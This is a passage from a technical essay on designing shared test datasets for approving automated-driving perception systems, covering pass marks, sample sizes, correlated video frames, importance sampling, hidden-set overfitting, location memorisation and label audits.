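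Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets its requirements even for children, the group they treat as most troublesome. Within 50 metres, SMIRK was far worse at detecting the worker. Each of the three people appears in about 30,700 pictures at that range, and SMIRK missed the worker in at least 2,591 of his, a miss rate of about 8.4% against a limit of 7%. This is not visible in the average miss rate of 3.2%. The car did brake in all four simulated drives in which he was in its path, but once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single bad picture could stop the car from braking for him.

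So a pass mark needs a limit for each group of people as well as for the total. It should also weight errors by the harm they do. Salay and colleagues measure dangerous misperceptions separately for each condition that affects perception, then multiply each rate by how often the condition occurs. Suppose 95% of encounters happen by day and 5% at dusk. One detector misses 1% of pedestrians in both conditions. Another misses 0.5% by day and 8% at dusk, so its average miss rate is lower, at 0.875% compared with 1%. If a miss at dusk does three times as much harm, because the driver is less likely to notice the pedestrian in time, the first detector has the lower harm-weighted score, at 1.1 compared with 1.675.

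Somebody has to choose the factor of three, and there's no purely technical way to do it, but writing it down at least lets people argue about the choice.

Scoring the car's action would also avoid a problem with the usual measure, which counts a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half the total area they cover. A box of the right height but a little more than twice as wide as the pedestrian counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right. Of the 533 false detections that remained in SMIRK's final test at all distances, 512 were of this sort, mostly involving children far away.

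### One set or many modules

Several German projects have worked towards criteria and methods that the industry could share. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes Pegasus, which set out to establish generally accepted quality criteria, tools and scenarios for releasing highly automated driving functions. A follow-up, V&V Methods, continued its work on the overall safety argument. KI Absicherung concentrated on the learned components. According to Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, the project had 28 partners and aimed to make the safety of AI in cars verifiable, with pedestrian detection as a central case. These aims concern methods, scenarios and arguments more than a fixed set of recordings that every car has to pass. Borg and colleagues offer SMIRK's data and safety case for others to reuse.

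Carmakers need a common test set to compare suppliers' detectors. If two suppliers test on different images, a carmaker can't tell whether 94% from one is better than 92% from the other. The companies that Heyn and colleagues interviewed had trouble telling suppliers what data they needed, and the usual purchasing arrangements made it harder to develop such software together. Carmakers and suppliers could write a shared specification into their contracts.

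The other argument is the amount of work involved, which matters most to small manufacturers. SMIRK took six organisations two years, and the method they followed requires 34 pieces of evidence. This work covered only one pedestrian at a time on an empty road in good weather. A small shuttle company can't repeat it for every condition in a town. It also has no established solution to copy. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, describe the assurance that AI in automated vehicles needs as "still not in place".

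But the objections are serious. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second at 1,280 by 960 pixels, while SMIRK uses a single camera that records at 752 by 480 pixels, so neither could rely on the other's recordings. Their operating conditions differ just as much.

Even the pass mark depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method used for SMIRK's safety case, allows weaker requirements for a learned component if other parts of the system compensate for its errors. A detector that misses 3% of pedestrians may be acceptable in a car whose lidar detects most of the ones it misses, but not in a car with only a camera. A single threshold would therefore be too strict for the first car or too lenient for the second.

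A modular set answers most of this by separating what everyone can share from what each manufacturer has to produce.

| Part | Shared by everyone | Specific to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Definitions of a pedestrian and of the right action | Who is driving |
| Operating conditions | The list of attributes and their ranges | Which modules apply, such as night, snow or UK crossings |
| Scenarios | Parameters, dummies and coverage rules | Recordings made with the vehicle's own sensors |
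| Planner properties | The formulas | Width, speed range and braking rate |
| Pass marks | Limits on harm for the whole vehicle, and the method for deriving the rest | Limits for each component |
| Reference networks and recordings | All of them | None |

To test automatic emergency braking, every manufacturer would run the same dummy across the same kind of street at the same speeds and record it with the cameras fitted to the cars it sells. The shared recordings would serve for practice, research and checking a laboratory's methods, but not as evidence about a car with different sensors.

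This arrangement makes results somewhat less comparable, because two manufacturers' recordings of the same scenario will differ in ways unrelated to their detectors, such as the exact position of the sun. It also costs more than downloading a finished set, so small companies would save less, although they would no longer have to invent the scenarios and rules. Modules can also miss combinations of conditions. A car could pass a night module and a rain module without ever encountering headlights reflected in a wet road, so the coverage rules have to apply across modules as well as within them.

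The dataset would also need an owner. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in any way that could suggest liability, even for a system that will only ever run in a simulator. None of the partners volunteered to store its 185 GB of data long term, and AI Sweden, a non-profit organisation, eventually agreed to. A dataset that helped decide whether real cars may be sold would bring far more liability and data, which is a good reason to give it to a public body with its own budget.

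## How large the dataset must be, and how to keep it valid

A dataset must contain enough cases to show that a system meets the pass mark. If a detector finds every pedestrian in 42 independent cases, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 7% of pedestrians, which was SMIRK's limit at close range. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. These figures hold only while the cases are independent, correctly labelled and unknown to the developers. These conditions are harder to maintain once a car's approval depends on the result.

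### Three divided by the number of cases

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all cases. It gets through one randomly chosen case with probability 1 − p, and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would be even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

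n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n cases without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 3/n.

If the rules allow one failure, the probability of passing becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 4.74, so establishing the same bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases. The table also shows how often a good system would pass.

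| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

Allowing no failures makes for the smallest test, but it rejects a quarter of the systems that are ten times better than required.

The formula holds only if the cases are independent and are a random sample of what the vehicle will meet, in the same proportions. The system must stay the same throughout, and the tester must notice every failure and fix the number of permitted failures in advance. If a tester plans for no failures in 30,000 cases but extends the test to 47,000 after seeing one, a system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

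Setting a separate pass mark for each group of people or each hazard multiplies the number of test cases needed. Ten groups need 300,000 cases if the rules allow no failures. Even a detector with a tenth of the permitted failure rate in every group would pass all ten only 5% of the time. Allowing one failure in each group would raise that to 42%, but the test would need about 474,000 cases.

### A hundred frames are not a hundred cases

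Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next. If each clip has m frames and the results within a clip have correlation ρ, then N frames are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 clips of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5, that is 100,000 / 50.5, or about 1,980. If the detector makes no mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 660, and not the 1 in 33,000 that the number of frames suggests. Longer clips would hardly help. With 1,000 frames in each clip, the set would grow to a million frames but be worth only 1,998 independent ones.

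A correlation of 0.5 isn't especially high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, reports correlations of about 0.9 among questions derived from the same rule. With about 45 questions per rule, each question provides only about a fortieth as much information as an independent one.

The driving dataset nuScenes has the same problem. Its 6,019 validation frames come from only 150 scenes, according to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). A perfect result on all 150 would show only that the program fails in fewer than 2% of such scenes.

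Testers can allow for this without knowing the correlation. They draw whole clips at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the score varies. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), an evaluation of video models, used this method on 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Some of its margins of error became 2.12 times as wide, as if there had been only about 6,000 independent trials.

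Clips can be related too, for example if one car filmed them on the same afternoon. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) therefore resample whole drives in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. For planning a test set, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the simpler and safer rule of treating the number of independent units as the sample size.

### Sixteen cases out of 1,024

Testers can estimate a failure rate from a random sample, but the sample may contain no snow, so they also check coverage. Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but as few as 16 well-chosen cases can include every pair of values from different attributes.

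Each cell in the table below is one case. The first digit gives the car's speed, the second the pedestrian's clothing and the third how much of the pedestrian is hidden, each on a scale from 1 to 4.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Low sun | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| Dusk | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Night | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

Every digit appears once in each position in every row and column, and any two positions together show all 16 pairs of digits.

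But only one case has both night and rain, and its clothing value is 1. If 4 stands for dark clothes, this set never tests a pedestrian in dark clothes on a rainy night. The 16 cases include only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, so a fault that needs three particular values has a one in four chance of showing up. Including every combination of three values takes 64 cases.

Pairwise coverage also misses attributes that nobody listed and differences within a value, such as between drizzle and a cloudburst if both count as "rain". It provides almost no information about failure rates, because a system can succeed once in a pair of conditions and still fail there often. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 in each of the 1,024 combinations would take about 30 million cases. An agreed set therefore needs one part chosen for coverage, to find faults, and another drawn at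 random, to measure how often those faults cause failures.

### Why fatal crashes are out of reach

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

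That is the best case. If some deaths occur, the authority must observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 of them to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers.

Recording 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour would take 11 million hours, about two million times the length of nuScenes. According to *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), labelling nuScenes cost 100,000 dollars. At the same rate, labelling alone would cost 200 billion dollars.

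Testing redundant systems separately can establish how often they fail together only if the correlation between their errors is known. Suppose a camera and a lidar system each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases, and two tests of 30,000 cases each would seem to be enough. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is about p² + ρp, where p is the miss rate of each system. A correlation of 0.01 therefore raises the joint rate to about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) notes that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature and that a low correlation must itself be shown by testing. In its most favourable calculation, with three subsystems, that test still takes about 5 billion frames.

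Mileage also loses its value as evidence when the car or its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini points out that inferring safety from mileage assumes that the system and its use stay the same (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list). A software update or a move to a new city can therefore restart the count, unless the manufacturer can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

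### Making dangerous situations more common

Importance sampling reduces the amount of driving needed by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and correcting for it afterwards. Each simulated trip gets a weight equal to its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the trips that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of simulated trips.

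Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those cases, which makes one crash per million trips. A simulator produces the cut-in on half of all trips, so each trip with a cut-in is weighted by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 simulated trips there are about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one per million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

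The method depends on knowing how common the danger is. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen on 1 trip in 2,000, the estimate is five times too low. The method also works badly for dangers that the designers overlooked. A trip without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, so a single crash on such a trip would add 2 / 10,000 to the estimate and make it about 200 times as high.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. At each moment, their simulator finds the nearby vehicle most able to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, a method they set out in *Part I* (2026). Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town in 936 hours. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about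 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

The laps also revealed faults that a list of scenarios could easily have missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout and the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, the system replanned its path and got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

This system is an easy test of the method because it crashes so often, about once every 330 miles, that ordinary simulation would also have found its crash rate fairly quickly. Importance sampling would save far more driving for a car as safe as a human driver, which crashes once in about 330,000 miles, but Liu and colleagues didn't test such a car. They also gave the system the exact positions of other road users instead of camera data, so the result covers its decisions and not its perception. Crashes among the simulated human drivers were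 almost as frequent as in real statistics, but this is weak evidence of realism because the researchers had tuned those drivers' errors to match real crashes.

Vehicles in service can supply the real-world evidence that simulation lacks. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in 275 days. Its data would also show how often dangerous cut-ins really happen, which could be used to correct the weights, and would reveal situations to add to the dataset. But this evidence arrives after the public has been exposed to the risk, so it can be used to confirm or overturn an approval but not to replace the tests before it.

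### What developers learn from a hidden set

The dataset needs a public part for developers to work with and a hidden part for the authority to use for approval. Developers can't train on the hidden part, but they still learn a little about it from each reported score.

Suppose a hidden set has 10,000 pictures, half of them with a pedestrian, and a developer submits 1,000 files of random yes-or-no answers. Each file scores slightly above or below 50%. The developer reverses the answers in the files that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of the 1,000 files for each picture. The combined file would score about 60% on the hidden set but only 50% on new pictures. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that the usual statistical guarantees become meaningless once the number of such attempts reaches the number of cases.

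Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than this example suggests. When researchers built new test sets for two image collections, models' accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, attribute most of this drop to differences between the old and new pictures, and note that the models kept their ranking. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) also reports little or no overfitting from reusing the original test sets.

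Fregonara and colleagues also tested the effect directly by training 36,000 models. They picked the best of 30 settings in two ways, by its score on the test set and by its score on separate data. For CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same setting in 48% of runs, and the average gain from using the test set was about half the normal variation between runs.

A stable ranking is reassuring for research, but an approval authority needs accurate scores because it compares them with a fixed limit. If every detector's score is a few points too high, some detectors pass when they should fail, even though the ranking is unchanged.

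Reporting separate results for each hazard and group of people makes this worse. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks using only the scores that a leaderboard might release. When the leaderboard released only new overall records, the attack produced a false winner (a program that ranked first on the reused test cases but not on fresh ones) in 49% of trials on average. When it also released results by task for any program that no earlier program had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%. These attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, a sensible rule would be to give developers detailed results on the public part but only a verdict on the hidden part, and to release the hidden part's details when its cases are retired.

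The number of attempts also needs a limit. A system exactly at the failure limit has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts on fresh cases. Keeping the total risk below 5% over ten attempts takes about 53,000 cases per attempt instead of 30,000. Cleverer methods, such as the algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), let developers check many successive models against one hidden set without overfitting to it. But for approval, two or three attempts per version seem enough to me, because a manufacturer should arrive with a finished product.

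### The same street in training and testing

Test images kept out of training may still be familiar to a network if it trained on other images of the same street. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test scenes came from different areas, then compared networks trained on the old and new splits, using scenes that neither had trained on.

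| Program | Trained on the original split | Trained on separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| Ego-MLP, which has no sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 |

The share of scenes on which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its score fell by 6.9 points at places that an original training drive had passed but by only 0.7 points elsewhere, which is strong evidence that it had memorised locations. Networks trained on the original split even drew roads that none of their cameras could see.

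Löwens, Funke and Condurache reached a different conclusion in *Driving on Memory* (2026). They removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and DrivoR did no worse on a test that included artificially redrawn views. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original recordings, two other networks lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The different tests and networks may explain the disagreement. Keeping whole districts out of the public part would be safest for an approval set.

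Simulators alone don't solve the problem. *Fail2Drive* (2026) changed the scenarios and objects in the CARLA simulator and found widespread overfitting among seven recent driving models.

Letting each manufacturer test with its own cameras also leaks the hidden scenarios, because the car records every one it drives through. The authority should therefore choose new speeds, positions and streets for each applicant, and keep its method of choosing them secret. Liu and colleagues randomise the traffic on every lap partly to make their test harder to game.

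### New versions and label audits

Roads, vehicles and cameras change, so the dataset needs regular updates. One workable plan is to replace a fifth of the hidden cases each year and move the replaced cases to the public part. The dataset should also change when the rules do, for example when a country introduces a new road sign.

A lower score on the new version may mean that the cases are harder or that developers had tuned their systems to the old ones. Frozen reference detectors can help distinguish the two. Suppose a reference detector that predates both versions drops from 90% to 87%, while a new commercial one drops from 97% to 90%. The new cases are probably about 3 points harder, and the other 4 points of the commercial detector's drop suggest overfitting.

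Labels need checking as well. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people search old datasets for every visible object. The new labels cover 60% more objects than the originals in KITTI and 5.1% more in Cityscapes. Most of the objects missing from KITTI were small or lay in areas the original annotators deliberately ignored. Among confidently identified objects at least 40 pixels tall, the missing ones equaled 2.4% of the original total. The new labels changed detectors' scores, but their rankings stayed largely the same.

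Even a labelling error rate of 0.1% is too high for a limit of 1 failure in 10,000. It would produce about 30 false alarms in a test of 30,000 cases, so somebody has to review every apparent failure. Labelling errors that hide real failures are more dangerous. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes, a detector that also overlooks the pedestrian is scored as correct. By the same zero-failure formula, showing that fewer than 1 picture in 1,000 has an unlabelled pedestrian would require independent auditors to check 3,000 randomly chosen pictures and find no unlabelled pedestrians.

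An audit can miss label errors or introduce new ones. Kang and colleagues describe an internal audit that missed a motorcycle close to the car. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, that automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors, and that careless corrections could add more errors than they removed.

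### Privacy, custody and cost

Recordings of public streets show faces and number plates. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists missing anonymisation tools among the faults that practitioners report. Blurring faces and plates changes the picture, and a detector might learn to recognise the blur, so the holder should compare results on blurred and unblurred recordings of people who have agreed to take part. If someone has a recording deleted, the holder should issue a new version and check that the dataset still covers the same conditions.

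Whoever holds the hidden part shouldn't sell driving systems or advise applicants. The holder should also log every access and every attempt, because the required size of the set depends on how many attempts the rules allow.

Labelling nuScenes cost about 100 dollars per 20-second scene. At that price, labelling 30,000 independent clips would cost 3 million dollars, and labelling ten separate groups of that size would cost 30 million, not including recording. Public money could pay for the shared scenarios, reference detectors and audits, as grants from the US Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation partly paid for the work in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the Michigan study. Applicants could pay a fee for each attempt at the hidden part. This would discourage repeated attempts, but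 the fee should be low enough for a small shuttle company to afford.

### Signs that a set has stopped measuring safety

| Sign | Likely cause | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise on the public part but not on the hidden part | Developers are tuning to the public cases | Publish new cases and ignore public scores in approvals |
| New systems lose more than old reference detectors on fresh cases | Overfitting to the hidden part | Replace the hidden part and allow fewer attempts |
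| Results fall when the same scenario moves to another street | The systems have memorised places | Test in districts absent from the public part |
| Most apparent failures turn out to be wrong labels | The systems have become more accurate than the labels | Audit the labels before comparing any more scores |
| Nearly every applicant passes easily | The cases are too easy, or cars really have improved | Compare with crashes and near misses in service |
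| Crash reports describe situations that the set lacks | Traffic has changed, or the original list was incomplete | Add the situations and retest approved systems |
| Systems with better scores don't crash less in service | The score measures something other than safety | Stop using it as evidence for approval until someone finds out why |

The last sign is the most serious. It is also the slowest to appear, because crashes are rare and fleets drive in different places. Near misses and hard braking are more frequent, so the holder could compare those with test scores first, as long as every manufacturer counts them the same way.
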